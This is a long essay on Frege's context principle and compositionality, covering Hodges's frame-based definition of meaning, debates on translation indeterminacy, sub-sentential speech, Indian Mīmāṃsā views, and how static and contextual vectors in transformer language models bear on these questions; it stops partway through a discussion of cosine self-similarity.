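In *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?*, Pelletier (2001) collected passages in which philosophers and linguists credit Frege with a central principle about meaning, and found that they had two different principles in mind. Rudolf Carnap started one tradition in 1947, when he became the first to name compositionality after Frege. Writers in the other tradition mean the context principle. Most scholars have thought the two opposed, because compositionality seems to make words basic and the context principle seems to make sentences basic. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called reconciling them "a notorious crux in Frege interpretation", although they did not think the principles strictly contradict each other.

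Under the rule in the *Grundlagen*, a word has meaning only within a sentence, but that meaning could still help determine the meaning of the sentence. Janssen's stronger reading rules this out, because on that reading only sentences have meaning. Janssen also observes that Frege seems never to state compositionality as a principle in his published work, though Janssen finds it in the spirit of the later writings. Frege's best-known statement of it is in a letter of about 1914, where he says that we can understand sentences we have never heard because we build their sense out of parts that correspond to the words. He wrote the letter about thirty years after the *Grundlagen*, so he may have changed his mind.

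Dummett thought that the principles belong to different orders. The sentence comes first in the order of explanation, because we explain what it is for a word to have a sense by what the word does in sentences, but the word comes first in the order of recognition, because we understand a new sentence through words we already know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) removes the conflict more simply. Compositionality is a claim about what *determines* what, and determination can run in both directions. For example, a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa, without circularity. Only a stronger claim, that sentences have their meanings *because* their words have theirs, conflicts with §60 of the *Grundlagen*. The usual arguments for compositionality don't establish that claim.

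### Three people and two verbs

If you take an expression out of a sentence, what remains is a frame, such as "___ runs". Hodges (2006), in *Architectural questions about theories of sentence and word meanings*, uses frames to define sameness of meaning. Two expressions e and f mean the same if, for every frame G:

G(e) is a sentence if and only if G(f) is a sentence, and

if they are sentences, G(e) and G(f) have the same meaning.

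Hodges calls the meaning that such expressions share their fregean value. The definition leaves open what the meanings of sentences are, so let them be truth values, and let the whole language consist of six sentences:

| | runs | smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | true | false |
| Bea | true | false |
| Cal | false | false |

"Ann" and "Bea" can replace each other in both "___ runs" and "___ smokes" without changing a truth value, so they have the same meaning. "Cal" differs from them because "Cal runs" is false, while "Ann runs" and "Bea runs" are true. The two verbs differ because "Ann runs" is true and "Ann smokes" is false. "Ann" and "runs" differ because replacing "Ann" with "runs" in "Ann runs" gives "runs runs", which is not a sentence. The six sentences never occur inside longer ones, so the two true ones share one value and the four false ones share another.

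"Ann" and "Bea" have the same meaning, A. "Cal" has the meaning C, and the verbs have the meanings R and S. Combining A with R gives a true sentence, and every other combination of a name's meaning with a verb's gives a false one. Anyone who knows this rule and the meanings of the words can work back to all six truth values. The derivation isn't circular, because the truth values were given at the start and it doesn't change them.

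The same thing happens in larger languages. Suppose that "Ann" and "Bea" have the same meaning, and add the phrase "the sister of ___". Any frame around "the sister of Ann" is part of a longer frame around "Ann", such as "the sister of ___ runs". So if no frame distinguishes "Ann" from "Bea", no frame can distinguish "the sister of Ann" from "the sister of Bea". The same argument works when several words change, because one can replace them one at a time. The meanings of the parts therefore always determine the meaning of the whole. Hodges calls the rules that combine these meanings Hayyan functions, after Abū Ḥayyān al-Andalusī, who argued in fourteenth-century Egypt that such functions must exist because people can create and use new sentences.

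In this construction a word's meaning comes entirely from sentences but never varies between them. "Ann" has the meaning A in both "Ann runs" and "Ann smokes". This is the version of the context principle that Musil had in mind for static vectors, and contextual vectors add nothing that it requires. A single sentence is also not enough to determine a word's meaning. "Ann smokes" and "Cal smokes" are both false, so the two names differ only in sentences with "runs". A model's vector for one occurrence of "Ann" can reflect the other sentences only through the model's training or the earlier text.

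### What the theorem requires

Hodges's extension theorem gives conditions under which the derived meanings leave the original ones intact. *On the Compositional Extension Problem* (Westerståhl 2004) presents the theorem with two conditions besides compositionality. First, every expression must occur in some expression that already has a meaning (here, a sentence). Second, expressions with the same meaning must share a category, so that replacing one with the other never turns sense into nonsense. If these conditions hold and the original meanings are compositional, exactly one extension to the whole language fits Hodges's definition. The extended meanings are also compositional, and synonyms still share a category.

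The requirement that the original meanings be compositional matters once sentences can occur inside other sentences. Suppose "Dot believes that Ann runs" is true and "Dot believes that Bea runs" is false. "Ann runs" and "Bea runs" are still both true, but replacing one with the other can now change the truth value of a larger sentence, so truth values are too coarse to serve as compositional meanings for this language. Hodges's definition still supplies compositional meanings, but they are finer than truth values, and "Ann runs" and "Bea runs" differ in meaning.

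Westerståhl also shows that some partial assignments of meaning cannot be completed compositionally. Suppose that "Cal" means the same as "Callum", and "Callum's mother" the same as "Eve", but "Cal's mother sings" differs in meaning from "Eve sings". Suppose too that "Cal's mother" and "Callum's mother sings" have no assigned meaning yet. The assignment breaks no rule so far. But compositionality would require "Cal's mother" to mean the same as "Callum's mother", and therefore the same as "Eve", so "Cal's mother sings" could not differ in meaning from "Eve sings".

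The condition on categories comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and English may not satisfy it. "Likely" and "probable" seem to mean the same thing, but "Alex is likely to leave" is good English and "Alex is probable to leave" is not. One can reply that the words are not synonyms, or that the odd sentence is meaningful but ungrammatical. The second reply seems better, since people who hear the odd sentence know what the speaker meant.

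The theorem settles only which expressions have the same meaning, not what those meanings are. Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, illustrates this with a language whose four sentences stand for pieces of fruit on his cupboard. Once the pattern of synonymy is fixed, he points out, one could use more fruit as the meanings of the words, or a set of lice. In many cases, though, the pattern is useful. Hodges (2005), in *A context principle*, notes that the construction yields Alfred Tarski's semantics for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", from the truth conditions of its sentences. Tarski had set out only to define truth for sentences.

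### Whistling, hearts and kidneys

If we add the verb "whistles", true of Ann and of nobody else, then "Ann whistles" is true and "Bea whistles" is false, so the two names no longer mean the same. Every old sentence keeps its truth value, and neither woman need have changed. On this definition, a word's meaning depends on all the sentences in the language.

As long as the old sentences keep their meanings, adding new ones can make synonyms differ in meaning but can't make words that already differ synonymous. "Ann" and "Cal" will differ in every larger language, because "___ runs" will still distinguish them. Kupffer therefore says that words are synonymous *in a language*. He quotes an earlier paper by Hodges on the discomfort this causes. If a larger language could make two synonyms differ, it's hard to see how anyone learns the meaning of one word without knowing the entire language. If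 no larger language could, someone has to decide what may ever be added, and people without the concept of belief would not have thought of adding "believes that".

Quine's pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" raises the same difficulty in English. Philosophers usually assume in this example that the two phrases apply to the same animals. If so, "Fido is a creature with a heart" and "Fido is a creature with kidneys" have the same truth value whoever Fido is. In a language with only such simple sentences, the phrases have the same meaning by Hodges's definition. The words "heart" and "kidneys" differ, since hearts pump blood and kidneys don't, but combining different parts can give the same value, as in 2 + 2 and 3 + 1.

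One way to distinguish "creature with a heart" from "creature with kidneys" is to add sentences. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart is a creature with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if "creature with kidneys" replaces the last phrase, because an animal could have had a heart without kidneys. The other way is to keep the simple sentences but give them richer meanings. Hodges's basic example takes a sentence's meaning to be the class of contexts in which it is true, so a context in which Fido has a heart but no kidneys distinguishes the phrases. The context principle doesn't determine which remedy to use. It derives differences in word meaning from differences in sentence meaning, so someone has to decide beforehand what the sentences mean.

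### Werning's argument against Quine

Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from scratch. The linguist can find out which stimulations make speakers accept or reject "Gavagai", a sentence they utter when a rabbit appears. Quine called this the sentence's stimulus meaning, and he accepted it as meaning proper for observation sentences, on which all competent witnesses agree. To translate the rest of the language, the linguist must cut the sentences into words and guess their English equivalents. Quine held that rival sets of guesses could fit everything the speakers do or would do, and that there is therefore no fact about which translation is right.

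Werning (2004), in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, replies with Hodges's theorem. If the observation sentences have their stimulus meanings and the three principles about context, compositionality and categories hold, only one pattern of synonymy is possible for all the words in those sentences. But "gavagai" could still refer to a rabbit, an undetached part of one, or a brief stage in its life, so Werning concedes that meaning, in the sense he defends, does not determine reference.

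Werning also considers how words like "exist" could occur in an observation sentence. One could attach an idle clause, as in "p or not p; and lo, there is a rabbit", where p is any sentence. But if two sentences occurred only in idle clauses, replacing one with the other would never make a difference, and they would count as synonymous under the theorem. To avoid this, Werning treats words like "exist" as part of the grammar.

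In *Hodges' Theorem Does Not Account for Determinacy of Translation* (2005), Hannes Leitgeb objected that different selections of sentences lead to contradictory verdicts about synonymy. Kupffer answers that the contradiction disappears if each verdict applies only relative to its selection, but this answer also undermines Werning's argument. Like the toy language before "whistles" was added, the observation sentences may fail to separate two words that other sentences of the same language separate, so the pattern they fix need not be the pattern for the whole language. Kupffer is right about this, and his point about fruit and lice raises a further problem for Werning, because a translator has to know which English word to write down, and a pattern of synonymy doesn't determine that.

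### From truth to probability

Since Hodges assumes nothing about the meanings of sentences, one can try putting a language model's probabilities in their place. A GPT-type model gives each possible next word a probability, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the text. Suppose a model of the toy language produces the six sentences with these probabilities:

| | runs | smokes |
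|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bea | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cal | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Now "Ann" and "Cal" have the same meaning, and "Bea" has a different one. Perhaps many people repeat a false rumour that Cal runs, or nobody mentions that Bea does. The derivation is as sound as before, but it now groups the names by what people write about them.

A text's probability is the chance that it will be produced, and it follows different rules from truth. "Cal runs" and "Cal does not run" can't both be true, but they can both be common or both be rare. Adding "or Ann runs" to the false sentence "Cal runs" makes a true sentence, but not a more probable one, because a text can never be more probable than its own beginning. Truth does influence what people write, so the two patterns will often overlap. A closer substitute for truth would be the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a sentence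 is true, though that answer can still be wrong.

The definition by frames and the proof that its results are compositional carry over unchanged. Every expression occurs in some text, as the theorem requires. The distinction between sentences and non-sentences is lost, because the softmax function gives every string of words a nonzero probability, and "runs runs" is merely very unlikely. The original meanings are not fully preserved either. Two texts may have the same probability but differ in probability when the same words follow both, so the derived meaning of a text is finer than its probability, just as belief sentences required meanings finer than truth.

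The most serious loss is synonymy. Two words will almost never have exactly the same probability in every frame, so practically every expression gets its own meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl (2010), in *Compositionality I*, point out that a language in which no two expressions share a meaning is automatically compositional, since there are no synonyms to swap. Knowing that such a language is compositional therefore gives us no further information about it.

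One could instead require only near-equality, counting two words as close if, in every frame, swapping them changes the probability of the text by a factor of at most 2. The one-at-a-time argument still works, and swapping three such pairs changes the probability by a factor of at most 8. But a single frame can keep two synonyms from being close. A good model should assign a much higher probability to "'Sofa' has four letters" than to "'Couch' has four letters". Hodges can exclude such frames by treating a quoted word as a name of the word, but a model of raw text has no rule that excludes them.

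Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, built a theory of meaning on text probabilities. Category theory describes objects through the arrows between them. In this case the objects are texts, and each arrow runs from a text to a longer one that contains it and carries the probability of the longer text given the shorter. In their illustration, the arrow from "red" to "red firetruck" carries 0.02 and the one from "red" to "red idea" 0.00001. The meaning of a text x is then the function that assigns to every text c its probability given x:

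hˣ(c) = π(c | x) if c contains x, and 0 otherwise.

Short texts thus get their meanings from the longer texts around them. Bradley and colleagues contrast this with *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), which starts with the meanings of words and uses grammar to compute the meanings of sentences. Like Bradley and colleagues' approach, *Fibrational linguistics* (2022) derives the meanings of constituents from the meaning of a whole sentence, such as "the cat sleeps", but it relies on the sentence's structure to do so.

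The function hˣ follows the direction of the context principle, from sentences to words, but it differs from Hodges's value. Hodges takes the word out and compares what is left, while Bradley and colleagues leave the word in. "A red sofa" has some probability given "sofa" but zero probability given "couch", because it doesn't contain "couch". As a result, no two different texts can have the same meaning. By one of their corollaries, the number linking the meanings of "sofa" and "couch" is 0 in both directions, the same as for "sofa" and "Tuesday".

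Their theory also needs no grammar, which they count as an advantage, but Hodges needs grammar to identify where a frame begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Geach, "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". This sentence contains the string "Plato was bald" but is not about Plato's hair. If you replace that string with the synonymous "baldness was an attribute of Plato", you get gibberish.

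Bradley and colleagues also define a kind of implication. In its simplest form, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". One article that mentions the French flag's red stripe but not blue would break the implication, even though the flag has both colours. A text saying that the French flag is red and has no blue in it would support the implication. So this is a relation between mentions, and calling it implication overstates it.

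Several follow-up papers make the mathematics more precise or bring it closer to comparing words. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2024), in *Directed Metric Structures arising in Large Language Models*, turn the probabilities into one-way distances by taking the negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, the distance from "red" to "red firetruck" is about 3.9, and the distance in the other direction is infinite. The 2021 paper had acknowledged that one might doubt whether there is a probability distribution over all possible texts. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, add markers for the beginning and end of a text, limit its length, and prove that every language model defines a category of this kind. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) applies the construction to word vectors. *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025)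 uses homotopy theory, which treats different objects as equivalent when one can be deformed into the other. Synonyms require some such looser equivalence.

In *Projective metric geometry of tropical nuclei*, Gastaldi, Jarvis and colleagues (2026) study structures closer to Hodges's frames. A nucleus starts from a table with, for example, words along one side and contexts along the other, and matches groups of words with groups of contexts. In the first toy table, the names "Ann" and "Bea" are matched with the single context "___ runs", because they are the only names that make it true and it is the only context they both make true. Once "whistles" is added, "Ann" also forms a group of its own, matched with "___ runs" and "___ whistles". Tropical nuclei do the same with numbers, such as log probabilities, instead of true and false. Because the word is no longer part of its context, "sofa"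 and "couch" can be close to each other, although the numbers would still be a record of what people write.

These functions describe what a model does with texts, and a contextual vector captures only part of that. In a GPT-type model, the final vector at the last word of "the bank of the river" determines the probabilities of the next word. It therefore belongs to the whole phrase, while Hodges's value for "river" would depend on every frame in which "river" can occur. Two phrases could have the same final vector and still lead the model to predict different later words, because it also uses the vectors it computed for the earlier words in each phrase.

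## A word standing alone

Hodges finds a word's meaning by looking at the sentences it can complete, so his construction has no sentences to work from when someone uses a word on its own. People often do this, as when a customer at a market stall says "Two red apples" and gets them. If words have meaning only in sentences, it is hard to explain how the seller understood. Transformers raise a related problem, because they have a vector for "apples" before they process any sentence.

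### Wittgenstein's two versions

Wittgenstein took up Frege's principle twice. In section 3.3 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), he says that only a sentence has sense and that a name has meaning only in the context of a sentence. Wischin points out in *El principio de contexto* that Frege, once he had distinguished sense from reference, gave both to sentences and to the expressions in them, whereas in the *Tractatus* only sentences have sense and only names have reference. The *Tractatus* treats a sentence as a kind of picture, in which names are arranged as objects might be, and a name by itself pictures nothing. Eva Picardi, whose work Cariani discusses, concluded from this theory that the young Wittgenstein could not have been using the principle in Frege's spirit.

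In §49 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein compares naming a thing to putting a chess piece on the board, which prepares for a move but is not itself a move. A thing does not even have a name except in the "language-game", his term for speech together with the activities it belongs to. He adds that this is what Frege meant. Wischin takes the remark as a sign that Wittgenstein had come to understand Frege better, while the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker thinks it unimportant. Picardi points out that Wittgenstein's "context" includes circumstances outside language, which Frege is unlikely to have had in mind.

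With this wider context, the sentence is no longer essential. In §2 of the *Investigations*, a builder makes a move in the game by calling out one word, "Slab!", and an assistant brings him a slab.

### "From Spain"

Dummett nevertheless used the chess comparison to defend the priority of sentences. He argued that a sentence is the smallest unit with which anyone can assert, ask or order something. If meaning comes from use, sentences have meaning first, and words have meaning only through what they contribute to sentences.

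Stainton (2000), in *The Meaning of 'Sentences'*, denies that only sentences can be used to make claims. Someone who holds up a letter and says "From Spain", or points at a chair and says "Reserved for tonight", has claimed something true or false with just a phrase. Stainton doesn't count book titles, or names called out to catch someone's attention, as examples, because speakers don't use them to claim anything.

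He thinks the argument is persuasive only because "sentence" has three senses. In the first, which is grammatical, a sentence is an expression built around a verb marked for tense and agreement. In the second, which concerns content, it is an expression that states a complete proposition once we know what words like "he" refer to. In the third, which concerns use, it is anything one can say by itself to perform a speech act. In the third sense, the premise that only sentences can be used alone is trivially true, but "From Spain" is then a sentence too, so the argument no longer shows that phrases lack a meaning of their own. In the first two senses, the conclusion would be interesting, but the premise is false.

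One might reply that "Reserved for tonight" is short for "This chair is reserved for tonight", with the beginning left unpronounced. Stainton has three pieces of evidence against this:

- Shortened sentences rarely open a conversation. It would be odd to walk into a room and say "Alex does too", but "Reserved for tonight" is fine.
- If Peter asks who is at the door and Ernie answers "The man from Paris", Rob can add "I wonder why". If Peter just exclaims "The man from Paris!", Rob can't.
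- Speakers who shorten a sentence normally drop a complete grammatical unit. "This chair is" isn't one.

Another reply is that "Reserved for tonight" has a second meaning, a whole proposition, when it occurs alone. Stainton objects that this would make practically every phrase in English ambiguous, and that the extra meanings are unnecessary because hearers can work out from the situation which object the speaker means.

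Devitt (2018), in *Sub-Sententials*, thinks hearers have less to work out than this. He argues that English has a convention that lets a speaker with an object in mind say that it is F by saying just "F", because a convention best explains why people regularly talk this way and others accept it. On his view, "From Spain" asserts that the letter is from Spain just as "This is from Spain" does, without any hidden words. He grants that a phrase occasionally asserts only a fragment, which the hearer has to complete. Merchant (2010) also replies to Stainton, and tries to build Stainton's insights into an account on which such phrases are elliptical in meaning.

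Even if Devitt is right about the convention, it doesn't restore the priority of sentences. To apply the rule that "F" can be used to say of an object that it is F, the hearer must already know what "F" means. So the hearer understands the phrase outside a sentence, wherever its meaning originally came from.

Stainton, in *The Context Principle*, works out how this affects Frege's rule. The rule survives as advice if it tells us never to consider a word *only* in isolation, which is still enough to stop us from mistaking mental images for meanings. The metasemantic claim that words get their meaning from sentences also survives, but Dummett's argument no longer supports it, and words might also get meaning from their use in isolation. The claim that people can understand words only in sentences seems false. Its defenders would have to say that a small child's "doggie" means "There is a dog".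 In Dummett's more cautious version, people may know a word's meaning by itself but can use that knowledge only in grasping a complete content.

None of this brings back the psychologism Frege opposed. Stainton argues that Frege needed to give priority only to whatever is true or false, which for Frege is ultimately the thought, not the sentence. The person who hears "From Spain" still grasps a complete thought about the letter. This defends Frege's purpose well but departs from his wording, since in 1884 he wrote of sentences.

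Whether people use words alone also affects Quine's argument that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. Stainton's example is the Spanish sentence "María no fuma" (María doesn't smoke). One can take "fuma" to mean *smokes* and "no" to mean *doesn't*, or take "María no" to name María and "fuma" to mean *doesn't smoke*. Other Spanish sentences rule out the second option, but Quine and Hilary Putnam thought that some rival interpretations would fit every sentence. If sentences are the only source of word meaning, nothing can decide between these interpretations. Words used alone might help, but perhaps not much, because anyone who points at a rabbit and says "Gavagai" is also pointing at the rabbit's parts.

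### From the sentence to the whole language

Quine also thought that Frege's unit was too small. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he credits Frege with moving from the single term to the statement, then argues that experience never tests a statement by itself. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers could have given up Newton's law of gravitation, but they assumed that there was another planet and found Neptune. The observation counted against the law and the list of known planets together, without settling which was wrong. Quine therefore took the whole of science as the unit.

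Donald Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about grammar. *Truth and Meaning* (1967) treats a word's meaning as something we abstract from all the sentences that contain the word. Those sentences contain other words, whose meanings we abstract from further sentences, so to give the meaning of one word we would have to give the meaning of every sentence in the language. Davidson remarks that Frege might have added that a sentence, too, has meaning only in the context of a language. In the toy language, likewise, adding the verb "whistles" separated "Ann" from "Bea".

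This revives the problem of how anyone could learn one word without knowing the entire language. Stainton mentions two replies, which defenders of Frege's principle can also use. They can say they are describing what meanings depend on, not how people learn them. Or they can say that a learner works out what words mean from a limited set of simple sentences, then uses those words to understand the other sentences. The second reply is hard to reconcile with Davidson's holism, because if a limited set of sentences is enough to teach a word, it is less clear why the word's meaning should depend on every other sentence.

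### "Bring the cow"

Indian philosophers argued about the same issue more than a thousand years before Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Literal-Nonliteral Distinction in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes a split over how words combine within the Mīmāṃsā school, which interpreted the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts that prescribe ritual. The Bhāṭṭas, who followed the seventh-century philosopher Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, held that words first convey their own meanings, which are then connected into the meaning of the sentence. Defenders of this view pointed to "Bring the cow", "See the cow", "Bring the sheep" and "See the sheep", and argued that learners can understand these sentences only if "cow" contributes the same meaning each time.

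The Prābhākaras, followers of Prabhākara, held that words convey meanings that are already connected. One of them, Śālikanātha, conceded that hearing "cow" calls up the same thing every time, but considered this a memory and not yet a meaning. He also thought it simpler to give words one power than to add a second step that connects their meanings. Freschi (2011) explains that, on this view, the word meanings in a sentence influence one another, so a word would not mean exactly the same in a different sentence.

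B. K. Matilal and P. K. Sen compared this debate with Frege in the journal *Mind* in 1988. According to Freschi (2013), they found it too strong to say that words have no meaning outside sentences, and trivial to say that we need a sentence to understand them. They settled on an intermediate view, that a word's meaning is only its contribution to the sentence. Freschi suggests that Kumārila might fit the trivial version and Prabhākara the intermediate one.

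The second match seems imperfect because a word's contribution can be the same in every sentence, as it is for "Ann" in the toy language, whereas Prābhākara meanings vary. This variation makes the Prābhākaras a better precedent than Frege for contextual vectors. The memory Śālikanātha describes also resembles an input vector, since it is the same on every occasion and comes before the connected meaning.

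### What an input vector stores

The philosopher François Recanati uses the name "meaning eliminativism" for the view that people can arrive at what a word means on a given occasion without any stored meaning for the word. It is the extreme form of the idea that what a word contributes varies with use. Grindrod and Grindrod also associate the view with the philosopher Agustín Rayo and the psychologist Jeffrey Elman.

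A transformer would fit this description if its input vectors were only placeholders, or recorded only spelling and grammar. Grindrod and Grindrod thought this possible partly because a single input vector in RoBERTa has only 768 numbers, while the layers have tens of millions. But the model has 50,265 such vectors, or about 38.6 million numbers in total, which leaves plenty of room to store word meanings.

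Their 200 clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that starts with 200 centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. The clusters ranged from 1 to 1,524 entries. Some grouped entries by capital letters or by endings such as "-ing", and one contained word pieces that end place names, such as "ville" and "ford".

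Grindrod and Grindrod listed 67 clusters as clearly semantic, including clusters for smells, time zones, vampires and other Halloween figures, and words about division, such as "split" and "separated". They chose the labels themselves, and a few of the 67 clusters are doubtful. One groups "The", "And", "It", "But" and "That", which belong together because of their grammar more than their meaning. Other clusters, such as the one for American sports teams, reflect knowledge of the world, and Grindrod and Grindrod admit that the line between such knowledge and word meaning is blurred.

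They compared the clusters with published human ratings on five measures: pleasantness, concreteness, taboo, the age at which people learn a word, and iconicity, which is how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "boom". For each cluster, they tested whether its ratings could plausibly have come from a random draw from all the rated words.

One cluster contains "horrible", "disgusting", "terrible" and similar words. Of its 340 rated words, 270 (79 per cent) scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words in the vocabulary. Grindrod and Grindrod calculated the probability of getting the cluster's exact spread of ratings in a random draw, then compared it with the probabilities for 100,000 random sets of the same size. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a measure if fewer than 5 in 100,000 random sets would have a spread that improbable.

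| Measure | Rated vocabulary entries | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age of learning | 10,574 | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one measure and 6 to four, but none to all five. Chance cannot explain this, because testing 200 clusters on five measures makes 1,000 tests, which should produce only about 0.05 false positives at this threshold.

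It is less certain what the clusters are sensitive to. Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster may reflect another property that correlates with a rating. People learn common words earlier, for example, so the age measure may partly reflect frequency. They doubt the iconicity result, which might reflect word length, and they discount two of the six taboo clusters because each had only one rated word. They still think that grammar and word form alone could not have produced such results. That conclusion seems too quick for concreteness, the measure with the most hits, because several clusters contain only one part of speech, and a cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly" would probably differ in concreteness from a vocabulary full of nouns.

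The pleasantness result is harder to attribute to grammar, since "horrible" and "fantastic" have the same grammar but their vectors fall into different clusters. So the input vectors contain at least some information about meaning, and strict eliminativism is false of RoBERTa. This doesn't show that the later layers rely on that information. RoBERTa also uses the table of input vectors at the end, to score candidate words for a gap in the text, and this alone would tend to give similar vectors to words that fit similar gaps. Showing that the model uses the table as a dictionary would require altering the entries and seeing which later results change.

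The dictionary also has no entries for rare words. The model receives a rare word in pieces, and its layers have to combine the pieces into whatever the word means.

### A word fed in alone, and a word averaged over sentences

Researchers can also give a transformer a single word as its entire text. In the toy model from earlier, "bank" alone can attend only to itself, so its vector stays at (1, 1). Averaging its vector beside "river", (0.5, 1.5), and its vector beside "money", (1.5, 0.5), also gives (1, 1). The two methods may give different results in a trained model, where the layers do much more than mix vectors.

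In 2020 two groups compared the methods in real models. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, reduced contextual vectors to one vector per word, using five models with nine sets of trained weights. Pooling a word's vectors over many contexts significantly improved their quality on tests that assess the vectors directly, not through a larger system that uses them. Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, also compared encoding words in isolation with averaging their vectors over a set number of sentences.

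The choice of layer mattered too. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) summarises the disagreement at the time. Kawin Ethayarajh had found in 2019 that vectors from earlier layers matched human judgements of word similarity better. Bommasani and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the number of sentences, and that later layers did better when there were many. Vulić and colleagues recommended averaging over several layers instead of choosing one.

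*Where meaning lives* (2026) compares these methods in ten models, of both the BERT and the GPT type, by testing how well the resulting vectors predict people's ratings of words. It uses vectors for the word alone, the word in a template, and the average over 50 sentences drawn at random from a large collection of web text. Pilot tests showed diminishing returns beyond 50 sentences. GPT-type models mask the words after the target, so their averages reflect only the words before it.

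The advantage of averaging is not clear evidence for Frege's principle, even though a word's vector improves when the word has sentences around it. Models learn from long texts, so a lone word is an unusual input and may simply produce a poor vector. The average is also a new static vector, not the word's meaning in any particular sentence, and it smooths away the differences that contextual vectors were designed to capture.

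### Whether a stored vector breaks Frege's rule

RoBERTa's input vectors don't satisfy the literal reading of §62, but "From Spain" makes that reading hard to accept for human speakers too. Dummett's cautious version fits the model better. The input vector is like knowledge of a word that someone isn't using. But the model can use the vector on a single word without a sentence, much as "Two red apples" is enough for the seller at the market stall.

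If the principle is a claim about where meaning comes from, we should expect something like an input vector. The model learned its vector for "apples" from many contexts, much as a person learns a word in conversation and remembers it, and neither case is a counterexample to Frege. Stainton's qualification also applies, because a model doesn't learn only from sentences. If an input vector has a meaning at all, that meaning probably comes mainly, but not only, from sentences.

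## Words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank"

The English word "bank" has two unrelated meanings, the edge of a river and a business that looks after money. Linguists call this homonymy. Ghojogh and Babaie base their comparison between attention and Frege's principle on this example, but the example probably has little to do with the principle.

### Choosing a meaning and having one

A coach can be a trainer of athletes, a single-decker bus or a horse-drawn carriage. A dictionary lists all three, but you need the sentence, and often the situation, to know which one a speaker means. Baker and Hacker (2005), in *Contextual dicta and contextual principles*, accept this but think Frege evidently meant something else by the context principle. He regarded ambiguity as a fault of natural languages, which a logically perfect language would remove. The *Grundgesetze* supports their view. Frege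 wanted every name in its symbolic language to refer to exactly one thing, so context would have no ambiguity to resolve, yet Linnebo finds a form of the context principle in that book.

Another problem is that "The bank was muddy" can select the river meaning of "bank" only if the word already has that meaning, whereas in §60 of the *Grundlagen* the parts of a sentence get their content from the whole. Someone who thinks meanings are mental pictures could also accept that context disambiguates. They could say that "bank" goes with two pictures and that the hearer uses the rest of the sentence to choose between them. So disambiguation can't be the principle that Frege hoped would stop people from treating meanings as mental pictures.

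One reply, based on a passage that Baker and Hacker themselves discuss, is that Frege did let the sentence determine what a word means. In "Vienna is the capital of Austria", he takes "Vienna" to name a city. In "Trieste is no Vienna", he takes it to name nothing and to be part of the predicate, with a meaning close to "metropolis". As with "four" in "Jupiter has four moons", the word's meaning differs because its logical role differs, and only the sentence shows which role it has. But this doesn't help with "bank", because dividing "the bank is steep" and "the bank is solvent" into names and predicates gives the word the same role in both.

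Defenders of the metasemantic reading can also say that "bank" has two meanings because English speakers use it in two separate families of sentences. The principle would then explain why the word has two meanings, and choosing between them would be a later step. This seems right, but, as with "four", it concerns how a model learns its vectors, not how they change from sentence to sentence. Hodges's construction also needs the choice made before the derivation begins, because it starts from sentences that each have one meaning. "She walked to the bank" has two, so someone has to split "bank" into two words first.

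Homonymy is therefore a poor test of Frege's principle. It is still a good test of whether vectors preserve meaning, because the correct result is unusually clear. The vector for "bank" should differ between sentences about rivers and sentences about money, and stay the same within each group.

### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much contextual word vectors vary in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent network, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* A summary for the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the question with the word "mouse". A model might have one vector for the rodent and another for the device, or it might produce a new vector in every sentence.

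The main measure is self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a word's occurrences. For a word with occurrence vectors v₁, …, vₙ in a given layer, it is:

SelfSim = average of cos(vⱼ, vₖ) over all pairs with j ≠ k

The measure equals 1 if context makes no difference to a word's vector, and falls as the vectors for its different occurrences spread apart. Ethayarajh took sentences from a series of sentence-similarity tests and kept the words that appeared in at least five different contexts. "Dog", for example, occurs in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back.

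Raw cosine similarity can mislead badly here. In the toy model from earlier, "bank" had the vector (0.5, 1.5) beside "river" and (1.5, 0.5) beside "money", with a cosine of 0.6. The input vectors for "river" and "money" were (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a cosine of 0. Now add 10 to every number. The four points keep exactly the same distances from one another, but the cosines change:

| Pair | Before | After adding 10 |
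|---|---|---|
| "bank" beside "river", "bank" beside "money" | 0.6 | 241.5 / 242.5 ≈ 0.996 |
| "river", "money" | 0 | 240 / 244 ≈ 0.984 |

Someone who saw only the 0.996 would think that context had barely affected "bank", although two different words now score almost as high.

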